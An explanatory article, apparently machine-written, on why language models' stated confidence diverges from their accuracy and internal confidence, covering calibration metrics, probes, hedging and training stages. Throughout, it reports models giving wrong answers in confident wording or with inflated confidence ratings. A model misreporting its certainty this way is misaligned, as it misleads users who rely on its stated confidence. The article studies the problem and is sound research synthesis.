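# Why language models' stated certainty is decoupled from their knowledge

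## Stated certainty, internal confidence and correctness

A language model's wrong answers often have the same wording as its right ones. Asked for the capital of Mauritania, a model may correctly reply "It's Nouakchott". Asked for the capital of Tanzania, it may reply "It's Dar es Salaam", which is wrong because the capital is Dodoma. A reader who does not know the two capitals cannot tell from the replies which one to check. Both cities come from examples in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models word their certainty. In that study, the wrong answer about Tanzania began with "I'm confident".

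Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may help little. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had five small open models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on trivia and mathematics questions, and 13,121 of the 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but testing them requires separate measurements of different things that people call "confidence".

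### Three quantities

Stated certainty is the certainty an answer expresses, either explicitly or through its tone. Internal confidence is researchers' estimate of the model's own certainty, based on the probabilities behind the answer or on how the model responds when asked again. Correctness is whether the answer matches the facts. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinctions in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, where they call stated certainty "external certainty" and point out that users normally see only the wording.

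A strengthener such as "I'm sure" raises stated certainty, and a hedge such as "I think" or "perhaps" lowers it. A plain statement like "It's Nouakchott" has neither, but readers treat it as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

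*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines a claim's *decisiveness* as the probability that a reader would give to it being true, judging from the response alone. "He was born in 1961" scores near 1, while "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" scores lower. A second language model does the scoring, and its scores for common hedges broadly agreed with survey data on how people read the same phrases.

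The other form of stated certainty is a confidence rating, a number or category that the model gives on request. Ghosh and colleagues asked for ratings in three formats: a 0–100 scale, a set of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing in which a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Ratings in one format barely predicted ratings in another, so a single rating is weak evidence of any fixed quantity inside the model.

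### Estimating internal confidence

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score low merely for being long. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore use the geometric mean:

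$$c_{\text{token}} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a token score of about 0.71.

This score has two weaknesses. It measures confidence in a particular phrasing as well as in a fact, because a model may split its probability between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" when both are right. It also depends on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang held the answers fixed and changed only that text, the score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

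Checking whether repeated answers agree avoids the phrasing problem. When the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same question can produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a large open model for Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three dates were wrong, and the model's uncertainty was visible only when the answers were compared, since each one was formatted like a correct answer.

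Yona and colleagues turn this into a formula. They take an answer *A*, draw *k* further answers to the same question (20 in their experiments), and count how many contradict *A*:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ answers that contradict } A}{k}$$

The agreement score stays high if a model answers "Hawaii" in one sample and "Honolulu, Hawaii" in another, because the two answers do not contradict each other. Semantic entropy is a related measure of how widely sampled answers spread across groups with different meanings. Both measure the stability of the answers rather than their correctness, so a model that repeats the same mistake twenty times gets a perfect agreement score.

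A third approach looks inside the network. As text passes through the layers, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token; researchers call these numbers activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from them. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records the activations *h* at a chosen layer and token, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

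$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If a probe fitted to predict the correctness of a model's answers from its activations also works on questions it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about correctness. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fits one set of probes to correctness and another to the confidence rating the model then gives, so the two sets can be compared to see whether they use the same information.

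A probe may succeed only by detecting wording that makes a question look hard. Ghosh and colleagues check for this by comparing their probes with a classifier given only the question's text. Their probes predict disagreement among sampled answers, not correctness. A probe's success also does not prove that the network uses the information when it writes. To test that, researchers use steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes.

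### The stages of training

Several of the proposed explanations place the cause at a particular stage of training, so the order of the stages matters.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers produce a base model by showing a network large amounts of text and adjusting it to lower a loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. Suppose one continuation follows a phrase 60% of the time and another follows it the other 40%. A network that gives the first continuation a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98, while one that gives it 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the true frequency. Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of this argument and conclude that calibrated probabilities are a natural result of pretraining.

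A language model's probabilities are probabilities of text, and stated certainty is part of the text. The same loss that fits the model's prediction of the word after "the capital is" also fits its prediction of "I'm sure" to how often human writers use the phrase. Those writers were expressing certainty about what they knew themselves, rather than about what the model knows.

Developers usually combine several post-training methods to turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. In preference training, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the raters would choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human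 feedback (RLHF). Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, where they can check answers automatically and reward those that pass.

When a developer has released models from different stages of training, researchers can compare them. Zhou and colleagues compared three related OpenAI models: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. Released models can also differ in other ways, so such a comparison narrows down when a change arose but doesn't isolate its cause.

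### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

In the forecasting tests of *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), answers with a stated probability of 93% were correct 70% of the time.

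Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. The researcher sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. With $n_b$ answers in bin *b*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins. For example, one probe signal in Ghosh and colleagues' study had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

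Discrimination is a separate property, the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones, it is a count over all the pairs:

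$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the right answer higher} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{tied pairs}}{n_+ \times n_-}$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score that is always far too high can still reach 1.

In a made-up example, a model answers 20 questions and gives a confidence rating of 95% each time. On ten of them, the agreement among its sampled answers is 0.9, and it gets nine right. On the other ten, the agreement is 0.4, and it gets four right.

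Thirteen of the 20 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.65. Every answer has a stated rating of 0.95, so all the ratings fall in one bin and their ECE is the difference between 0.95 and 0.65, or 0.30. Their AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer is tied with every wrong one. Agreement has an ECE of 0 because it equals the accuracy in both groups, 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

The AUROC of agreement compares each of the 13 right answers with each of the 7 wrong ones, which gives 13 × 7 = 91 pairs. The nine right answers in the high group outrank the six wrong answers in the low group, which makes 54 wins. Pairs within the same group are ties, 9 in the high group and 24 in the low group, and each tie counts as half a win. The remaining 4 pairs are losses, because they compare a right answer from the low group with the one wrong answer from the high group. The AUROC is (54 + 16.5)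 / 91, or about 0.77.

Now suppose that the model says 65% every time. Its ECE drops from 0.30 to 0, but its stated confidence still doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point with a constant 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason. A method that lowers ECE may only have taught the model its average accuracy.

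The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Score given to the 20 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.318 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| Sampling agreement | 0 | 0.77 | 0.165 |

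The Brier score also splits into parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within the bins. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and here it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Lowering confidence from 95% to 65% removes a reliability error of 0.09. Replacing the constant 65% with agreement adds a resolution of 0.0625, which comes entirely from distinguishing the two groups of questions.

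### Faithfulness

Calibration and discrimination compare a score with the facts. Faithfulness compares stated certainty with internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Yona and colleagues define it for a response containing *m* claims as one minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{A} \bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

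If the model in the example words all 20 answers with full decisiveness, a score of 1, the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence is 0.1 on ten answers and 0.6 on the other ten, so mean faithfulness is 0.65. This equals the accuracy only because agreement is perfectly calibrated in the example. When every answer is fully decisive, mean faithfulness equals mean internal confidence, so a model with more stable answers scores higher even if its wording is the same.

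To correct for this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins of internal confidence and give each bin equal weight, a metric they call conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that always answers decisively then scores 0.5, which they use as a baseline. But by the same formula, a model that hedged every answer to a decisiveness of 0.5, regardless of its internal confidence, would score 0.75. A cMFG score above the baseline can therefore come from uniform hedging, so readers should also check the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which the 2024 paper plots.

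Decisiveness assumes that a phrase means what a human reader takes it to mean, but a model might use "perhaps" consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore average the sampling agreement over all sentences containing a given marker and call the average the marker's internal confidence. If sentences with "perhaps" averaged 0.8 on every set of questions, the word would reliably indicate that level of confidence, even though most people would take it to mean a lower one.

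Wording that faithfully reflects a model's internal confidence can still mislead. Yona, Geva and Matias imagine a model that was trained on conspiracy channels and absorbed some of their falsehoods. Because it gives a false answer every time, decisive wording would match its internal confidence, and hedging would misreport it. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can remove them. The one wrong answer in the high-agreement group of the worked example is an error of this kind.

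### Five explanations and what each predicts

The explanations for assertive errors differ in where they place the cause, and each predicts something that an experiment could find.

- Models learn an assertive register from written text, whose authors mostly state things flatly. Base models should then already sound assertive, before any post-training.
- Human raters dislike hedging, and preference training passes the dislike on. Hedges should become rarer at that stage, and reward models should score a hedged answer below the same answer without the hedge.
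- Tests and training tasks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only gain. Models should guess more where the grading rewards guesses, and less where errors cost points.
- The network produces its wording separately from its internal signals of correctness. Probes should find a readable signal even when the wording ignores it; Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, for instance, report that accuracy and stated confidence lie in nearly perpendicular directions of one model's activations.
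- The model has no access to its own chance of error. Probes and sampling should then fail as well, because there is no signal for the wording to express.

These explanations can be true together. Training text may supply an assertive style that preference training strengthens and grading rewards. The last two explanations can each account for different errors by the same model, even though they look like opposites. In the 20-question example, six of the seven wrong answers had an agreement of 0.4, but the model stated 95% confidence for every answer and so left out that warning. The seventh had an agreement of 0.9, so wording that matched agreement would have presented it as nearly certain.

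## How far stated certainty departs from accuracy and internal confidence

The wording of a model's answers varies with their accuracy, but only loosely. In an early study, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models that were public in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They gave each model 284 multiple-choice questions under 49 prompts, 125,244 queries in all, and searched the replies for hedges and strengtheners. With no instruction about certainty, about 5% of answers contained either. The rest were plain statements such as "The answer is (A)". Telling the models to reason step by step raised the share to 16%, and explicitly asking how certain they were raised it to 65%.

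Across every prompt except the default one, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a hedge. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, and those with a hedge 32%. Random guessing would score 25%. The markers carried some information, but a reader who relied on every strengthened answer would have been wrong nearly half the time. Multiple-choice questions encourage one-letter replies, so the 5% figure may understate how often the models hedged in conversation.

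### Level and ranking

A model's stated certainty can be too high or too low on average, or it can be hardly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For numerical ratings, average confidence minus accuracy measures the first problem, and AUROC measures how well the ratings rank right answers above wrong ones.

If a model's stated certainty is consistently too high or too low, a user can correct for it using past results. For example, if answers the model rated 90% certain were right 60% of the time on similar questions, the user can read 90% as 60%. This correction doesn't help when the model gives right and wrong answers the same ratings, because the adjusted ratings would still be the same for both.

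In research mathematics, one model's stated probabilities were far too high on average. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for nearly three weeks, and the researchers verified its solutions with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

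The probabilities still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved two of the 42 problems it had rated below 60%, and three of the eight it had rated from 80% to 89%. The model chose the problems itself, which may have exaggerated its overconfidence, because a list of the most promising problems will tend to include those whose chances it has overestimated. The ranking result rests on only nine successes, some of which came from linked problems that the model solved with the same argument.

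In a small case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. DeepSeek V4 matched 23% of the answers correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing, but its stated confidence averaged 88%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 67%. For five of the six models, confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness.

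Lee chose these texts because their style is misleading, with the teenager writing the most formal answer. Because there are only three texts, a model's ratings also vary mainly between repeated attempts at the same puzzle. This makes ranking harder than it would be on a set of questions ranging from easy to hard, so the result shows that ranking can fail completely, but not how often it does.

### Difficulty and the level of ratings

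How far models' stated confidence departs from their accuracy, and in which direction, depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and preregistered their main analyses. The newest models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but ten of the 11 were underconfident on a set of science questions that were easy for them.

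How difficult a question is depends on the model. The table shows results for five of the models on the same 86 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

| Model | Right (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 88.8 | +55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 85.6 | +49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.4 | 71.4 | +26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 98.0 | +1.5 |
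| o3 | 96.5 | 81.5 | −15.0 |

GPT-4o stated higher confidence than o3, although its accuracy was 60 points lower. A user who chose between the two models by their stated confidence would have picked the less accurate one.

For another set of questions, the researchers filled in an answer, told each model that the answer was its own, and asked for the probability that it was correct. Of these answers, 52.1% were true. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average probability of 95.7%. Even if it had rated every true answer at 100%, its ratings of the false ones would have averaged about 91%. The average for o3 was 53.8%, close to the share of answers that were true.

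Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compare each stated probability with the real one from American life tables. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

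Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It occurs whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Ratings are then too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if they are right on average. The overall nine-point gap therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

The effect was weaker on average in the five reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, than in the six models the researchers classed as chat models. For each model, they measured the slope of overconfidence against question difficulty. The slope is 0 if a model's ratings fall as fast as its chance of success, and 1 if they do not fall at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at 1.00.

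The reasoning models also ranked the questions better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, against 0.48 for the chat models. They also used finer gradations, with 61% of their ratings being multiples of five, compared with 91% for the chat models. The grouping is rough, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash counted as a chat model but had a slope of 0.19, close to the reasoning models' average.

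Memorised life tables may explain some of this advantage. A second language model judged that 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's LifeEval responses and half of o3's used specific values from the tables. The tables cannot explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed signs of memorised values in only one of 751 responses and still had a slope of 0.18. The hard-easy effect remained among responses with no such signs, but only 36 of these were from o3, and o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41.

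For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, Michael and colleagues also compared ratings with the token probabilities of the chosen options. The token probabilities were usually higher, and slightly worse calibrated. They are weak evidence of internal confidence, because the models had written out their reasoning first. Once the text contains "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was.

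### Newer models

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy varied widely across tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy. In Lee's matching task, it stated 64% confidence and was right 63% of the time. On the factual questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. The Ultra version's gap on open conjectures was 51 points. The tasks differed in format, so difficulty alone may not explain the range, but no single correction would fit all four.

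The portrait study also found that a model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when its confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones only modestly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.5 points on the study's measure of this separation, and the highest score was 12.4, for GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the models in the study's earlier group, from June 2026, scored near zero and were also overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick by 29 points.

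On the factual questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence ratings were too high and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the condition where the evidence was "buried", it rated 118 of 123 answers at 90 or above, including 22 of its 26 wrong answers. Four of the five answers it rated lower were wrong, but there were too few low ratings to help much. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of ratings and was better calibrated. Ghosh and colleagues also found ratings crowded near the top of the scale in small open models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that this is not confined to weak systems.

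Some newer models state low confidence on a hard task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. The table shows the results for public texts, including stories, scientific papers and Reddit comments. The last column gives the share of all answers that named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence.

| Model | Right (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | Confident errors (%) |
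|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9 | 14.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7 | 23.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8 | 22.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9 | 13.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 43 | 5.1 |

Four of the five models stated confidence within eight points of their accuracy, although they were usually wrong. The hard-easy effect is therefore only a tendency. Naming one author out of a great many is obviously difficult, whereas a misleading trivia question may look easy.

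GPT-6 models were also overconfident when judging whether texts contained hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found gaps between confidence and accuracy of 16 points for GPT-6 Sol and 18 for GPT-6 Luna. On one type of hallucination, Luna's judgments were right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. Across what the study calls decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%.

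### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets to see whether each model uses its own hedges consistently. For each hedge, they computed marker internal confidence, the average sampling agreement of the sentences that contain it.

The values for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, show how much a hedge's meaning can change with the task.

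| Hedge | Obscure people and works | Detecting hallucinations | Science exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model had more internal confidence when it said "possibly" in an answer to a science question than when it said "probably" in an answer about an obscure film. A reader who had learned what its hedges meant on one task would misread them on the other. On the science questions, internal confidence for all five hedges fell between 0.86 and 0.99, so a reader could learn little from which hedge the model used.

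The other models have the same two problems. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the marker values was 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, even though the agreement scores of individual answers usually ranged from 0 to 1. To test transfer, the researchers used marker values from one set of questions to predict the internal confidence of sentences in another. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 when both sets came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from different ones. The error rose for every model, though only from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

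Hedges could still be useful if their order stayed the same across datasets, with "probably" always ranking above "possibly". The order initially seems stable, since the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models. A correlation of 1 means that two datasets put the markers in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

But Liu and Cohan also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they removed unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. It fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. In these models, the presence of a hedge is a fairly stable sign of lower internal confidence, but the choice of hedge adds much less information about it.

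The gap can be even wider in individual sentences. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" whether the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, yet none of its sampled answers contradicted the claim. That hedge averaged 0.35 on the same dataset.

The prompt in these experiments told each model to convey its uncertainty with at most one marker per sentence, so the results do not show how models hedge by default. Zhou and colleagues' models had rarely expressed uncertainty unprompted. When the experimenters told four of the models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, the differences between hedges became smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of marker values fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

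### Wording in reasoning traces

A reasoning model has many more chances to express doubt in its reasoning trace, the working it writes out, than in a short answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) divided traces into steps and scored the decisiveness of each one. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered 87% of the competition mathematics questions correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.75. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, its accuracy fell to 11% but its decisiveness fell only to 0.55. For a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, accuracy fell from 63% to 6% and decisiveness from 0.83 to 0.68.

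Both models sounded less sure on the harder questions, but their decisiveness fell far less than their accuracy. The comparison is indirect because accuracy is measured on the final answer and decisiveness on the steps leading to it. A trace can contain many correct and properly confident steps before one mistake makes the final answer wrong.

Training on reasoning traces can also push wording the other way, toward hesitation. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistants with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The retrained models wrote with more hesitation, self-questioning and correction. On a set of graduate-level questions, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. For the Qwen model, decisiveness fell from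 0.96 to 0.58 and estimated confidence from 0.91 to 0.82. In both cases the wording became much more cautious than the change in estimated confidence justified, so a more hesitant trace doesn't necessarily reflect the model's confidence more faithfully.

How faithful a trace seems depends on how internal confidence is estimated. The researchers estimated it in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities combined with the network's activations, and by sampling. In sampling, the model continues from the same point ten times, and a second model checks whether each continuation agrees with the original step. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with sampling agreement. The decisiveness of a trace's wording is thus much more closely related to how predictable its next words are than to whether the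 model would take the same step again.

The absolute scores deserve less weight than these correlations. The token measure has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divide it by eight and cap the result at 1 to put it on the same scale as decisiveness. A different divisor would change the apparent gap between wording and internal confidence. Apart from creating or removing ties at the cap, it would not change the order of the traces, so the rank correlation would stay the same.

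## Assertive wording learned from written text and demonstrations

Pretraining alone can separate a model's wording from its knowledge, because the model learns its hedges from people who were describing their own certainty.

### How the loss treats an answer and a hedge

Suppose someone asks a base model for the capital of Tanzania, and the model has begun its reply with "It's". It gives Dodoma a probability of 60% and Dar es Salaam 40%. The software picks one at random in those proportions, so the reader sees either "It's Dodoma" or "It's Dar es Salaam", a plain statement that doesn't show the 60/40 split.

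A hedge has to come from a different probability. Suppose the model opens 5% of its replies to questions of this kind with "I think", and that the phrase doesn't change the split between the cities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its parts:

$$\Pr(\text{I think it's Dodoma}) = \Pr(\text{I think}) \times \Pr(\text{Dodoma} \mid \text{I think it's}) = 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.03$$

The table compares this question with one on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%.

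| Reply | 60/40 split | 99/1 split |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 57% | 94.05% |
| Plain and wrong | 38% | 0.95% |
| Hedged and right | 3% | 4.95% |
| Hedged and wrong | 2% | 0.05% |

The model hedges 5% of its replies to each question, although it is 40 times as likely to be wrong on the one about Tanzania.

Nothing in the loss directly corrects this, because it never compares the hedge with the chance that the model's own answer is wrong. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model learns how people express confidence, rather than how often they are right when they do. Their position paper comes from a company that advocates a different kind of model, and it includes no experiment of its own on this point.

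Obscure facts are hard for both people and language models, so their doubts partly overlap, and a model can lower its loss a little by hedging more on subjects that make people hesitate. But an author's confidence can also differ from the model's knowledge in either direction. A schoolchild may write "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra", a fact that appears thousands of times in the model's training data. An engineer may state the default value of an obscure setting flatly, in the only document that mentions it. The model has seen too little to learn the value, but it has seen plenty of engineers' prose, so it can produce a wrong value in an expert's tone. Rare facts often come from specialists, so the text may sound most assured where the model has the least training data.

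### The answers that people leave out

People who don't know the answer to a question seldom write a reply. If a thousand people read a question on a forum and three know the answer, those three may reply while the other 997 write nothing. A model trained on this text learns that replies to such questions give an answer. But the model has to reply to every question it is asked, including those it knows no more about than the 997 did.

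This selection argument holds even if all three authors are right and have good reason to be sure. Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's summary of their work that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. In the paper, they prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if the text contained none. A model could thus learn from authors who were always right and justifiably sure, and still make mistakes in the same assured wording.

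Nobody can count the replies that people did not write, so the evidence for selection is indirect. If the selection explanation is correct, a base model's rate of hedging should depend on the kind of text it learned from and should not rise much on questions that text doesn't cover. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found this pattern in models for several languages. The researchers drew 30 continuations of each prompt and counted markers such as "perhaps", "not sure" and "I don't know". The English model, trained on web text, used them about 4% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. A model trained on Wikipedia almost never used them, even when it made up facts about time machines.

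No model in any of the languages hedged significantly more on the unfamiliar questions, although the models' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, was higher on them. When the prompt began "The population of Mars is approximately", GPT-2 XL continued with 6.6 billion people and added a population density. These models are small and weak by current standards, and unusual text can raise perplexity even when the model's answer is right. The result is therefore better evidence that hedging follows the style of the training text than that the models detected gaps in their knowledge.

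The same study shows why the number of hedges is a poor guide to a writer's doubt. Officials writing in classical Chinese used many courteous formulas, such as "This foolish minister does not know". A model that reproduced these formulas as often as they appear in the texts would sound humble on every subject, even where its answers were accurate.

### Certainty phrases as imitation

If a base model has learned certainty phrases mainly as features of style, putting a confident phrase before its answer should not make the answer more likely to be correct than a hedge would. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested this on GPT-3 in *Navigating the Grey Area*. They followed each trivia question with one of 50 phrases, including strengtheners such as "I'm certain it's" and hedges such as "Maybe it's", and let the model complete the sentence. Average accuracy was 40% after strengtheners and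 47% after hedges.

Some phrases lowered accuracy far more than others. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" led to the right answer 14% of the time, while many other phrases led to it every time. Verbs that presuppose a fact, such as "realize" and "know", caused most of the gap between strengtheners and hedges. On one set of trivia questions, hedges also led to higher accuracy than strengtheners in five of the six OpenAI models tested, though the difference for GPT-4 was only three points, 82% against 79%.

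After a hedge, GPT-3 spread probability slightly more evenly among the alternatives to its top answer, which is consistent with greater doubt. But its accuracy was also higher after a hedge, so phrases that human readers take as signs of doubt accompanied better answers.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto suggest that the model was imitating the training texts that contained each phrase. To check, they counted five hedges and seven strengtheners in a public collection of pretraining text, looking at posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The last row of the table uses their counts to show the phrase "I know" separately.

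| Uses per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 222 | 436 |
| Strengtheners | 280 | 104 |
| Strengtheners other than "I know" | 34 | 35 |

They conclude that people use strengtheners when asking and hedges when answering, so a prompt with a strengthener resembles a question more than an answer. But almost all of the difference for strengtheners comes from "I know". Without that phrase, strengtheners are equally common in questions and answers, and "I know it's" was not one of the 50 phrases in the experiment. The counts therefore give little support to this explanation of the accuracy gap, although some other kind of imitation may still explain it.

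The counts are more useful for describing how people write answers. There were about 64 hedges and 15 strengtheners per thousand answers, so at least 92% of the answers contained none of the 12 phrases. A longer list would have found more, but plain statements are clearly the usual form. Hedges were about four times as common as strengtheners, but many of them didn't express doubt. In a sample of answers containing "I think", the researchers found 25 that used it to give instructions or corrections politely, as in "I think this should work for you".

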